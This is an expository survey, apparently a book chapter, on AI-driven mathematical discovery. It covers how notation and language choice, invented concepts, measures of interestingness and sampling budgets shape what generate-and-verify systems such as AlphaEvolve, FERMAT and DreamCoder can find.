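Notation can shorten proofs as well. In *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, Epstein gives the example of proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are written as 2x and 2y, their sum is 2(x + y), which is obviously even. A program that can only test whether a given number is even could check a million sums without getting any closer to a proof. Epstein writes that the right representation makes discovery nearly effortless, but this is fair only if we don't count the effort of finding the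 representation.

### Why programs favour regular objects

A search among programs, like FunSearch's, favours orderly objects. In the puzzle about graphs with 50 vertices and no short cycles, the best answer is the Hoffman–Singleton graph. It has 175 edges, but a few lines of code can build it. The graph contains five pentagons and five stars, each with vertices numbered from 0 to 4. In a pentagon, edges join numbers that differ by 1, and in a star, they join numbers that differ by 2. An edge also joins vertex j of pentagon h to vertex h × i + j of star i, for all h, i and j from 0 to 4. All of this arithmetic is modulo 5.

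Most graphs have no short description. Fifty vertices form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not have an edge, so there are 2¹²²⁵ graphs. Fewer than 2²⁰¹ programs are at most 200 bits long, so almost every graph needs a much longer one. The graphs with short programs have a pattern the code can use. Georgiev and colleagues add that many different programs may produce the same well-structured object, which gives a search more chances to find it.

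This preference is misleading when good objects have no pattern. Suppose we want a graph on 1,024 vertices in which no 20 vertices are all joined to each other and no 20 are all unjoined. One simple pattern is to split the vertices into 32 groups of 32 and join two vertices only if they are in the same group, but this fails because all 32 vertices in each group are joined to each other. If we toss a coin to decide whether to join each pair, the chance of failure is below one in 10¹⁵. Paul Erdős used this kind of argument in 1947, and mathematicians spent decades looking for explicit rules that do nearly as well. A short program can produce such a graph if it can call a random-number generator, so the language should include one.

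Similarly, AlphaEvolve's programs built Nikodym sets in three dimensions from complicated high-degree surfaces, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the approach by hand, using lower-degree surfaces and relying more on probability, and obtained a better construction. For objects that amount to long lists of numbers, AlphaEvolve's search mode avoids the preference for patterns, because only the search program has to be compact.

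### Learning rules by proposing programs

Writing candidates as programs can be a large advantage when the target is a short rule. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* on 13 yes-or-no rules, such as whether a string is a palindrome or a number is prime. For each rule they drew 200 labelled examples. They showed GPT-5-Thinking 100 of them, and it proposed up to five Python programs without feedback on its earlier proposals. The researchers kept the program with the fewest errors on the other 100 examples and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

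With inputs of length 100, the chosen programs were right on every test example for 10 of the 13 rules. They scored 96.9% on a rule about counting cycles in graphs, 80.6% on whether a number plus 47 is prime, and 50.1%, no better than guessing, on a rule based on the cryptographic function SHA-256.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the same examples by gradient descent. Four of the rules depend on parity, which is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. On these, the networks scored between 48.6% and 54.3%, whether they started from scratch or from a pretrained model. For the parity of ten positions, a smaller network fitted all 100,000 of its training examples but did little better than chance on new inputs. That rule is one short line of Python, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten positions out of 100. A choice with nine of them right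 predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one, so gradient descent gets almost no guidance.

Classical learning theory explains why so few examples can be enough. Suppose a learner tries programs in order of length and returns the first that agrees with all m examples. If the true rule has a program of L symbols from an alphabet of A symbols, the error on new inputs is at most

(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m,

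except with probability δ. For L = 10, A = 128 and δ = 1%, about 585 examples guarantee an error below 10%. But there are 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, strings of that length to try. One more symbol raises the number of examples by only about 50, while it multiplies the number of strings by 128. The LLM's job is to avoid most of this search.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language. GPT-5-Thinking is far more capable than the networks in the comparison, and it had presumably seen code for palindromes and prime numbers many times. It succeeded within five attempts, so the right programs must have been quite likely from the start. The SHA-256 result supports this reading. A correct program can be very short because Python's standard library includes the function, but SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that the labels look random, and nothing in the examples would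 lead the model to propose it.

### How mathlib limited the Kakeya proofs

A proof in Lean can be short if mathlib already contains the theorems it needs. The system must also prove any theorem that is missing. So although Lean can express almost any proof in principle, the library limits which ones a system can realistically find.

The proof for AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets in three dimensions was convenient to formalise because every step was already in mathlib. The construction uses square numbers modulo p, and its size has an exact formula. For p = 5, it contains 53 of the 125 points, which matches the formula. Georgiev and colleagues checked the formula against the construction for several primes, which gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof before AlphaProof formalised it. Proofs of this kind count the points in overlapping pieces and correct for the overlaps. They are long but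 fairly elementary.

The elliptic curves that AlphaProof could not handle in four dimensions are defined by certain cubic equations. Modulo p, such a curve has roughly p points, but the exact number can differ from p by up to about 2√p, in a way that no simple polynomial describes. This is why the result for the size of the Kakeya set is only an estimate, with an unspecified error on the order of p^(3/2). Counting the points for particular primes could not test such an estimate, so the team could not use its other automatic check either. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

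Lean can express statements about elliptic curves, but Georgiev and colleagues don't say how much of AlphaProof's difficulty came from gaps in Lean's library mathlib and how much from the argument itself. The distinction matters to anyone planning a similar search, because people can fill gaps in a library without changing the system that uses it.

### Testing a language before the search

The simplest way to test a proposed language is to collect solved problems of the same kind and write their known answers in it. Odrzywołek automated a version of this. He started with 36 constants, variables, functions and operations, removed them one at a time, and had a program check whether the remaining ones could still express the full list. To find an expression for √(x² + y²), for instance, the program replaced x and y with two constants and looked for expressions with the same numerical value.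 A match at one point can be a coincidence, so he verified the formulas separately.

This test should run in the software the search will use. Some of the shortest EML formulas rely on ln 0 being −∞, which works in the Python library NumPy. Lean sets ln 0 to 0, so a direct translation of those formulas fails there.

If the language can't express a known answer, it helps to record what is missing. Several problems outside AlphaGeometry's original language involved linear equations or moving points, and a few new kinds of statement covered them. Extending the language to inequalities might also require new deduction rules, so the designers have to decide whether the extra problems justify the work.

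If the language can express an answer, the next thing to measure is the answer's length. In a grammar, this is the number of symbols. In Lean, it is the amount of proof that remains after using everything in mathlib. If known answers are much longer than anything the search has found before, the language probably needs more definitions. The look of the notation seems to matter less, at least for language models. Chervonyi and colleagues got similar results whether they trained their models in AlphaGeometry's own language or in natural language.

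Coverage figures are too high if the designers used the same problems to decide what to add to the language. This may be true of AlphaGeometry 2's 88%, since the team measured it on the problems it was extending the language to cover. It is better to set some solved problems aside until the language is finished. Even if the language can express the answers to all 20 such problems, up to about 14% of similar problems could still be outside it, at the 95% confidence limit. The share could be higher among unsolved problems, some of which may be unsolved because they need a concept that nobody has defined yet.

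## Letting the system invent concepts and decide which matter

A search system that lacks a useful concept could try to define it. It would then have to search for definitions as well as answers, and decide which definitions to keep. A proof checker is little help with that decision, because almost any definition is formally acceptable.

### What a new definition can do

A definition names something that the language could already express, so it can't make any statement in the old vocabulary newly provable. Suppose a proof uses the word "even", with the definition "n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k". If we replace the word with the phrase throughout, every step is still valid, and the definition becomes the trivial statement that the phrase is equivalent to itself. If the conclusion doesn't contain the word "even", it hasn't changed, so the longer proof establishes the same theorem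 without the definition.

A new axiom changes what is provable. Set theorists who adopt the continuum hypothesis as an axiom can prove things they couldn't before, including the hypothesis itself. Some apparent definitions are really axioms. "Let c be the fraction whose square is 2" assumes that such a fraction exists. None does, so any statement can be proved from that assumption. Lean prevents this by requiring either an explicit expression for c or a proof that such a thing exists.

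Definitions can save space, especially when they build on each other. If d₁ stands for x × x, d₂ for d₁ × d₁, and so on, then d₄₀ written out in full contains about a trillion copies of x.

The pigeonhole principle shows how much this can matter for proofs. It says that if n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, at least two of them share a hole. A computer can represent this with variables p(i, j), each true if pigeon i is in hole j and false otherwise. To prove the principle, it assumes that no two pigeons share a hole and looks for a contradiction. Resolution, a method behind many automated provers, has a single rule, which concludes "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has length at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, a bound that *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) revisits.

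Extended resolution, which Grigori Tseitin introduced in 1966, also lets a proof define new variables in terms of earlier ones. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains that this can turn an exponentially long proof into one of polynomial length. For the pigeonhole principle, *Hardness measures and resolution lower bounds* (2013) gives the definitions that achieve it. The idea is to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon has just left. The new variable q(i, j) records where pigeon i is afterwards:

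q(i, j) is true exactly when p(i, j) is true, or p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j) are both true.

If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now, and there is one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After n − 1 rounds, two pigeons are left with one hole, which is the contradiction. For n = 100, the proof needs 333,300 defined variables. Each definition mentions three variables from the round before, so a variable from the last round, written out in full, would contain 3⁹⁹ (about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷) occurrences of the original variables.

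How much definitions shorten a proof depends on the proof system. Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic, can reason about whole formulas instead of only lists joined by "or". *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) notes that Samuel Buss found polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle in these systems without any added definitions. Whether one can always eliminate definitions from propositional logic without making proofs unreasonably long is a major open question, according to *Encoding TLA+ set theory into many-sorted first-order logic* (2015).

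An example by the logician George Boolos shows how a missing concept affects a search. A property D holds for 1, and whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next one. Three more axioms describe a fast-growing function f, and the task is to prove that D holds for f(5, 5). Even f(3, 5) has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger. A standard first-order prover has to work up from 1 more or less one number at a time, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) estimates that its shortest proof takes around f(5, 5) steps.

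Boolos also gave a short proof in second-order logic, which can make statements about all properties. It relies on the notion of an "inductive" property, one that holds for 1 and passes from each number to the next. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) supplied suitable shorthand definitions by hand, and automated provers then found the necessary lemmas and the short proof. Given the definition of "inductive", the provers take only milliseconds. Part of the gain comes from the stronger logic, but the provers already had that logic and a person still had to supply the concept.

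### AM, HR and the limits of small examples

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, was an early attempt to have a computer choose its own concepts. It started with basic concepts such as sets and lists. According to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 243 rules of thumb guided what it defined and pursued. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

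Lenat and John Seely Brown explained much of this success in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. Lisp is built around lists, which made the programs for elementary set theory very short, so a small change to a meaningful program often gave another meaningful one. For example, one Lisp program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then applying itself to the rest. Without the comparison of first elements, the same program tests whether the lists have the same length, which leads easily to the concept of a number. In number theory, AM's definitions became longer in Lisp, small changes mostly produced nonsense, and the discoveries tapered off. Lenat's choice of language put elementary arithmetic within AM's effective support, but not much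 beyond it.

HR, which Simon Colton developed in the late 1990s, forms concepts with a small set of general production rules. One rule puts "there is" in front of a variable, turning "x × z = y" into "there is a z such that x × z = y", which defines "x divides y". Walsh describes in *The Limits of Model-based Discovery* how HR used examples to decide what to pursue. Given a few small groups, it invented the concept of an Abelian group, one in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. All its examples happened to be Abelian, so it conjectured that all groups are. A program called Otter tried to prove each conjecture, and if Otter failed, another program, MACE, looked for a counterexample. MACE found a non-Abelian group, and adding it to the examples allowed HR to form further concepts.

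HR ranked concepts that split its examples into categories above concepts that fitted nearly all or nearly none of them. This worked well enough for it to find several new integer sequences that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences accepted. But Walsh, who worked on HR, points out that some concepts don't show up in small examples. The smallest simple group that isn't cyclic has 60 elements, so a program given only smaller groups would conjecture that all simple groups are cyclic, and MACE could not find a counterexample that large.

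His other example concerns p(n), the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. Srinivasa Ramanujan noticed from the first 200 values that p(5n + 4) is always divisible by 5, and found similar patterns for 7 and 11. For decades, mathematicians found almost no others. In 2000, Ken Ono used the theory of modular forms to prove that such patterns exist for all larger primes, and follow-up work produced more than 70,000 of them. One is that p(11,864,749n + 56,062) is always divisible by 13. A table would have to run to about p(107,000,000) to include ten cases of this pattern, and a program searching the table would also have to test an enormous number of other possible patterns.

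More examples don't always help either. Walsh cites a bridge program that guesses the hidden cards many times, works out the best play for each guess and picks the play that comes out best most often. For simple game trees, David Basin and Ian Frank showed that the chance of finding the best overall strategy this way falls rapidly towards zero as the tree grows. A play can look best for every guess because the program wrongly assumes it will know the cards later. Walsh concludes that discovery also needs theory, the kind that let Ono prove his result with almost no computation.

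### Keeping what worked

A system can extract concepts from problems it has solved instead of inventing them in advance. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, alternated between solving programming tasks and looking for fragments its solutions shared. It added a fragment to its library if this reduced the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, if an eight-symbol fragment occurs in five solutions, replacing it with a one-symbol name saves 35 symbols, while the definition adds about eight. A neural network learned which library functions each kind of task was likely to need. One of DreamCoder's solutions sorts a list of numbers. In the original language, this program would have needed 32 function calls, and the team estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

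Compression is a sensible way to score a concept, but it only works on solutions the system has already found. Naming a fragment saves space only if the fragment occurs in several of those solutions. If the system can't solve a problem without some new concept, compression can't supply that concept unless solutions to easier problems happen to use it too.

LLMs have made it easy to store lemmas in the same way, though storing them doesn't mean the system will use them. LEGO-Prover, from 2023, collected lemmas while it worked through a set of problems. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si found no evidence that later proofs directly reused the stored lemmas. LEGO-Prover's advantage over simply prompting the model also disappeared once they accounted for the computation it used. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) stores lemmas for a narrower purpose. It collects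 the ones it proves while working on a hard problem and makes them available to later attempts at the same problem, where they are much more likely to be relevant.

### Learning which concepts to pursue

FERMAT, the environment that Tsoukalas and colleagues built in 2025, is a modern version of HR. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and sends the conjectures to an automated prover. Colton and his colleagues wrote HR's measures of interestingness by hand. FERMAT's measures are Python programs that an LLM evolves, much as FunSearch evolves constructions. Each program scores the concepts found so far, and the scores determine which ones FERMAT develops further. A program does well if FERMAT rediscovers many items from the team's list when using it in 60-second runs. For number theory, the list contained 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.

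The team ran this evolution in two ways. One was a small-scale version of FunSearch. The other, EvoAbstract, regularly prompted the LLM to extract useful subroutines from the best programs and put them in a library for later programs to use. The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT rediscovered per run from three starting points.

| Measure of interestingness | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
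|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best measure from HR | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved without a library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved with a library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

HR's best measure gave higher scores to concepts that took fewer steps to construct. Evolution clearly improved on it, but the library made little difference. With four runs per setting and large variation between them, the gain on basic arithmetic could easily be chance. In the other two settings, the library sped up early progress and then held it back, because the LLM kept producing variations on the stored subroutines. The researchers call this abstraction "lock-in".

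The same list served both to evolve the measures and to evaluate them, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to steer towards known mathematics. It doesn't test whether the measures would pick out a valuable concept that isn't in any textbook. Even within known mathematics, the system struggled with concepts that other concepts depend on. Starting from basic arithmetic, it found prime numbers, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes.

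### Why correctness does not measure value

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) generated and machine-checked an impressive-looking identity involving π, the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function. Most of its factors equal 1, and the identity simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2. A proof checker accepts it just as it would accept an important theorem.

One alternative is to learn from what mathematicians single out. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for theorems in mathlib, the Lean library. He used three signs of interest: whether a file's documentation lists a theorem among its main results, whether the theorem appears on a curated list such as "100 theorems", and whether it has a name. He then used a simple statistical model to predict each sign from properties of the statement and its proof. Given two theorems from the same area, only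 one of which mathematicians had singled out, the model ranked that one higher in 78% of cases for main results and 83% for the other two signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. The model favoured theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several areas of mathematics. I'd be wary of using such a model as the score in a search. People wrote these theorems without trying to score well on it, whereas a search could find short statements with long, pointless proofs.

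The results were much worse for definitions, which are what a system that invents concepts has to judge. The model ranked the right definition higher in 61% of cases when it used only the properties of the definitions themselves. A model based only on how much later results used the definition reached 68%, and an LLM judge reached only 55%. A model trained on theorems did hardly better than chance. Gangloff also found from the library's history that the form of a definition doesn't predict its later use. His LLM judges were open models from 2024, so a current model might do better. But if he is right that the value of a definition lies in what it makes possible, a system can only assess that value by keeping the definition for a while and building on it, which takes a lot of time and computation.

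### The Flood and Harvest theorem

Li and colleagues ask how much valuable mathematics a generator can find when it can check correctness perfectly but has to learn from examples what is valuable. In their model, F is the set of formally valid statements, and H is the subset of valuable ones. The generator can use a verifier to check whether a statement is in F. Its only information about H comes from the literature, which grows by one valuable statement at a time and will only ever contain a fraction α of H. In each round, the generator outputs one statement that isn't yet in the literature. Coverage is the fraction of H that the generator eventually produces. Valid statements outside H are called trivia.

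The verifier can't show which valid statements are valuable. If two possible versions of H lie in the same F, its answers are the same for both, and only the literature can help tell them apart.

The main theorem concerns a case in which the literature, too, fails to show which valid statements are valuable. In this case, all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all are valid. In world A, the valuable statements are a fraction α of the even-numbered ones, evenly spread. In world B, all even-numbered statements are valuable, but the literature contains only those that would be valuable in world A. The generator sees exactly the same publications in both worlds. It can safely produce statements of the published kind, but an opponent who controls the order of publication can always publish the next one before the generator produces it, which limits the generator to half of them. In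 world B, the generator therefore covers α/2 of the valuable statements.

To do better in world B, the generator has to try the remaining even-numbered statements, all of which are trivia in world A. If it tries only finitely many, its coverage in world B is still α/2. If it keeps trying them forever, it eventually produces them all and reaches

(1 − α) + α/2 = 1 − α/2.

If a third of the valuable mathematics is in the literature, the best guaranteed coverage is therefore 1/6 when the system may produce only finitely many trivia and 5/6 when it may produce infinitely many. The system can reach 5/6 by trying one doubtful statement in each of rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which produces at most 1,000 trivia in the first million rounds.

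The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which calls trivia a "provable necessity". The generator that achieves 5/6 produces no trivia in world B, and it risks producing them only because it isn't told which world it is in. The exact figures hold only for this kind of example, with publications in the worst possible order and a generator that uses no randomness. For other cases, the paper gives only a weaker guarantee. Coverage counts everything the generator produces over an infinite run, however late, and the model puts no limit on computing power, so the theorem gives no estimate of how much trivia a real project would produce in a year.

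The most important assumption is that nobody tells the generator that one of its statements is worthless. In the example, one such remark about a doubtful statement would reveal that the generator is in world A. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that examples of both valuable and worthless statements make full coverage possible in a closely related model. The practical lesson for a real search is to record which correct results people rejected as uninteresting, because neither the verifier nor the literature contains that information.

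### Exploring a space or changing it

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a conceptual space from transforming it. Exploration finds new things that the existing rules allow, such as a new theorem in Euclidean geometry. Transformation changes the rules so that impossible ideas become possible, as when mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and obtained other geometries.

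Geraint Wiggins formalized the distinction between exploration and transformation in 2006. He describes a creative system by three sets of rules, which determine what belongs to the space, how the system moves through it and how it evaluates what it finds. Transformation changes the rules for membership or movement. Because these rules can be written in some language, the possible rule sets form a space that a system can search with its own rules for moving and evaluating. In this account, transformation is exploration of the space of rule sets.

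EvoAbstract works this way, searching for programs that change how FERMAT moves from concept to concept. This outer search is limited by its fixed set of features for describing concepts and by a score based on a list of known results. It also does not change FERMAT's production rules, and Tsoukalas and colleagues call inventing such rules automatically an open problem.

Whether a change counts as a transformation depends on how we define the space. A new definition in Lean doesn't change the expressible set, but it can bring proofs into the effective support that a search couldn't otherwise have reached on any realistic budget. That may be enough of a transformation for someone running a search. A new axiom goes further because it changes which statements have proofs. But a search for axioms needs some way to score them, and it's unclear what that score could have been for some of the greatest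 discoveries.

### Could a language model have found general relativity?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three types. Deduction derives consequences from rules, induction infers rules from many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He accepts that AI systems are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. His test case for abduction is Einstein's general relativity.

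Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory of gravity was so accurate that there was almost nothing to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that looks for the shortest description of the data might well have added the planet and kept Newton's equations, because curved spacetime complicates the theory before simplifying it.

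Deduction would have helped Einstein later, once he had his physical assumptions. He and Marcel Grossmann came close to the correct equations in 1913 but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks a modern LLM could plausibly do this part if given Einstein's assumptions. But deduction can't supply the assumptions. Einstein arrived at the central one, that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, by imagining a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy believes this required a simulation of physical experience, which LLMs lack, so he proposes giving AI systems interactive models of the physical world. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and says mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

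Zahavy's point about the missing error signal is strong, and it applies directly to generate-and-verify systems. If the score measures fit to existing data, it would have done little to move a search in 1907 away from Newton's theory. But Zahavy also says that an AI could plausibly have noticed the conflict between Newtonian physics and electromagnetism, so a search that scored theories by how well they fit together would have had an error signal. His claim about physical experience is much less well supported. He shows how Einstein arrived at the idea, but not that this was the only way, and he reports no experiments with LLMs.

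In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) disputes only the claim that every act of scientific abduction requires continuous physical interaction with the world. He argues that a good diagram can substitute for this interaction by making a hidden structure visible. His evidence is a session in July 2026 in which he showed Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion a gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked Claude to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ideas that might improve his own model.

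The figure showed a sphere covered in short lines with an arrowhead at each end. Claude observed that cosmologists draw the same kind of picture for weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. It proposed that the mathematics of gravitational-wave memory is equivalent to a standard method for mapping that matter. One can test this by splitting a pattern on the sphere into waves numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, from coarse to fine. In both fields, the central operation multiplies wave ℓ by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), apart from a constant factor. The product is zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both methods lose those two waves.

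Farmer acknowledges that this was one uncontrolled session and that he suggested the search strategy himself. The figure contained labels and equations, so the model may not have got the idea from the visual similarity. He also can't rule out that earlier sessions with the same model influenced this one. The checks took place in the same workflow as the discovery, and nobody has replicated them independently. He doesn't claim that the connection is new to science, or that models can make such discoveries reliably or without guidance. To test this, he has designed a benchmark of 30 figures, including misleading ones that a good system should reject, but he has not yet reported results.

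His example also belongs to a special class he calls identity abduction, which proposes that two known structures are the same. He doesn't expect his approach to produce causal hypotheses or new mechanisms. If we accept the session as a case of abduction, it is a counterexample to a universal claim about bodies, but it leaves open whether a model could have come up with Einstein's principle. His example is also easier for a machine to check than Einstein's principle. A computer can compare two operations on a sphere in a fraction of a second, whereas testing the prediction that gravity bends starlight had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919.

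## Estimating what the generator can produce within a budget

A candidate can be short and easy to check and still never appear, because the generator hardly ever writes it. Let p be the chance that one try produces an acceptable candidate. As before, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently has a small probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p tries. For p = 10⁻⁴, that is 30,000 tries, or $300 at one cent per try. For p = 10⁻⁹, it is 3 billion tries, or $30 million. A million tries at that probability would have only a 0.1% chance of success.

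By the same rule, if n tries have all failed, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. After 10,000 failures, p could still be one in 100,000, in which case another 300,000 tries would probably include a success. It could also be zero, and we can't tell which from the failures alone.

The formula requires independent tries with the same success probability p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this excludes methods in which a model uses feedback to repair its earlier attempts. Most generate-and-verify systems work this way, but the formula still applies if we count a whole run as one try. If a run with a fixed budget succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success.

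### Averages over many problems

On a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves to such averages, and its data include up to 10,000 tries per problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the slow decline in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

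Suppose the values of p on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k tries is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. A problem with p = 0.5 has less than a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten tries, so nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a much smaller p. In general, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ. With a = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes about ten times as many tries.

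Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 competition problems with the Pythia family of language models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. A steadily improving benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence that more attempts will solve any particular unsolved problem, whose p may be far smaller than typical.

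### When a loop eventually finds everything

In a real loop, p changes from round to round. Avestimehr and colleagues use their NOVA model to ask when such a loop will find every valid item in a finite set. They prove that it eventually does, with probability 1, under four conditions:

1. The system never loses a valid item that it has accepted.
2. Every valid item that is still missing keeps getting enough chances to appear. If we add up its chances of appearing in each round, the total grows without limit.
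3. Whenever a valid item appears, the verifier accepts it with at least some fixed probability above zero.
4. The verifier never accepts an invalid item, and the store contains none at the start.

Whether an item eventually appears depends mostly on the condition about repeated chances. Suppose its chance of appearing is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. These chances add up to infinity, and the probability that the item is still missing after T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the item has a 50% chance of never appearing. Retraining can break this condition by making earlier successes more and more likely at the expense of everything else.

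A verifier that rejects 99% of good candidates only slows the loop down, because the theorem requires only that it accept them at some fixed minimum rate. The ban on false positives keeps invalid items out of the store. If the other conditions hold, the loop would find the valid items even without that ban.

The theorem gives no limit on the waiting time. An item with a constant chance of 10⁻³⁰ per round meets the condition but takes 10³⁰ rounds on average to appear.

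Avestimehr and colleagues also prove what they call an exploration barrier. If no update adds anything to the generator's support, the loop can only find valid items that were in the support at the start. This follows almost immediately from the definition of support, since the generator can't produce an item it gives zero probability.

An LLM's support usually contains almost everything it could write, so the barrier excludes very little. For this reason, Avestimehr and colleagues say that the relevant notion for such models is effective support. But their proof does not apply to effective support, because it can grow while the support stays the same. In the earlier example of a target three changes away, storing the first two changes raises the target's probability per proposal from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. So the barrier doesn't show that a loop can't improve on what its generator could do at first.

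### What a growing number of discoveries costs

A generator that has found the easy items tends to produce them again. To estimate the effect of these repeats, Avestimehr and colleagues rank the valid items by how often the system generates and accepts them over the whole run. They assume that the item at rank j makes up a share of the accepted outputs proportional to 1/jᵅ, with α above 1.

After S valid draws, the item at rank j has appeared about cS/jᵅ times on average, where c is a constant. This average is above 1 for ranks up to about (cS)^(1/α), so the system has probably found most of the items up to that rank and few beyond it. The number of distinct discoveries D therefore grows like S^(1/α), and the number of valid draws needed for D discoveries grows like Dᵅ.

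With α = 2, 100 discoveries take on the order of 100² = 10,000 valid draws and 1,000 take on the order of 1,000,000, so ten times as many discoveries require a hundred times as many draws. If the shares are exactly proportional to 1/j², the totals are about 5,300 and 524,000. The average number of draws per discovery rises from 53 to 524, and by the thousandth discovery, each further one takes about 1,050. The number of draws grows much more slowly when α is smaller. With α = 1.2, ten times as many discoveries require only 16 times as many draws.

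The relation between valid draws and discoveries depends on the assumed shares and stops holding once the system has found a large part of a finite set. To turn valid draws into a budget, we also have to assume that the proportion of valid candidates and the rate at which the verifier accepts them stay above some fixed level. If either shrinks towards zero during the run, the required budget can grow faster than Dᵅ. The result gives the expected number of discoveries for a given budget, which isn't quite the same as the expected wait for the thousandth discovery.

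Avestimehr and colleagues say that the law is not universal. A system that shows the generator what has already been found and prompts it for something different may spread its draws more evenly and need fewer of them. The law also doesn't apply to a search for one particular proof, where only that proof's p matters. For a search that collects many results, α is fairly easy to estimate from the logs. If doubling the number of accepted draws yields 41% more distinct results, α is about 2.

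### What a transformer can compute

One possible reason for a very small p is that the model can't carry out the computation that leads to the answer. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers and then output one token (a word or part of a word). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such networks can compute in principle.

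The network has the same number of layers however long the text is. A shallow circuit can do the work of one layer, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the work of all of them. If the numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length n, one pass through the network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and size polynomial in n can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates.

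Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but tracking five cups through a long series of swaps probably isn't, because the position after each swap depends on the position before it. Nobody has proved this, and it isn't even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰ even if their width grows polynomially with the length of the text. Letting their depth grow slightly with the length probably takes them beyond it.

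A model can also write down intermediate results and read them again, which is called chain of thought. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a fixed-depth model can do a longer computation by writing a longer chain. The table gives the survey's main results, which are for idealised transformers that differ slightly from row to row.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
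|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing beyond roughly quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes a record of each move. To find the symbol at the current position, it adds up the past moves to work out where the machine is, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

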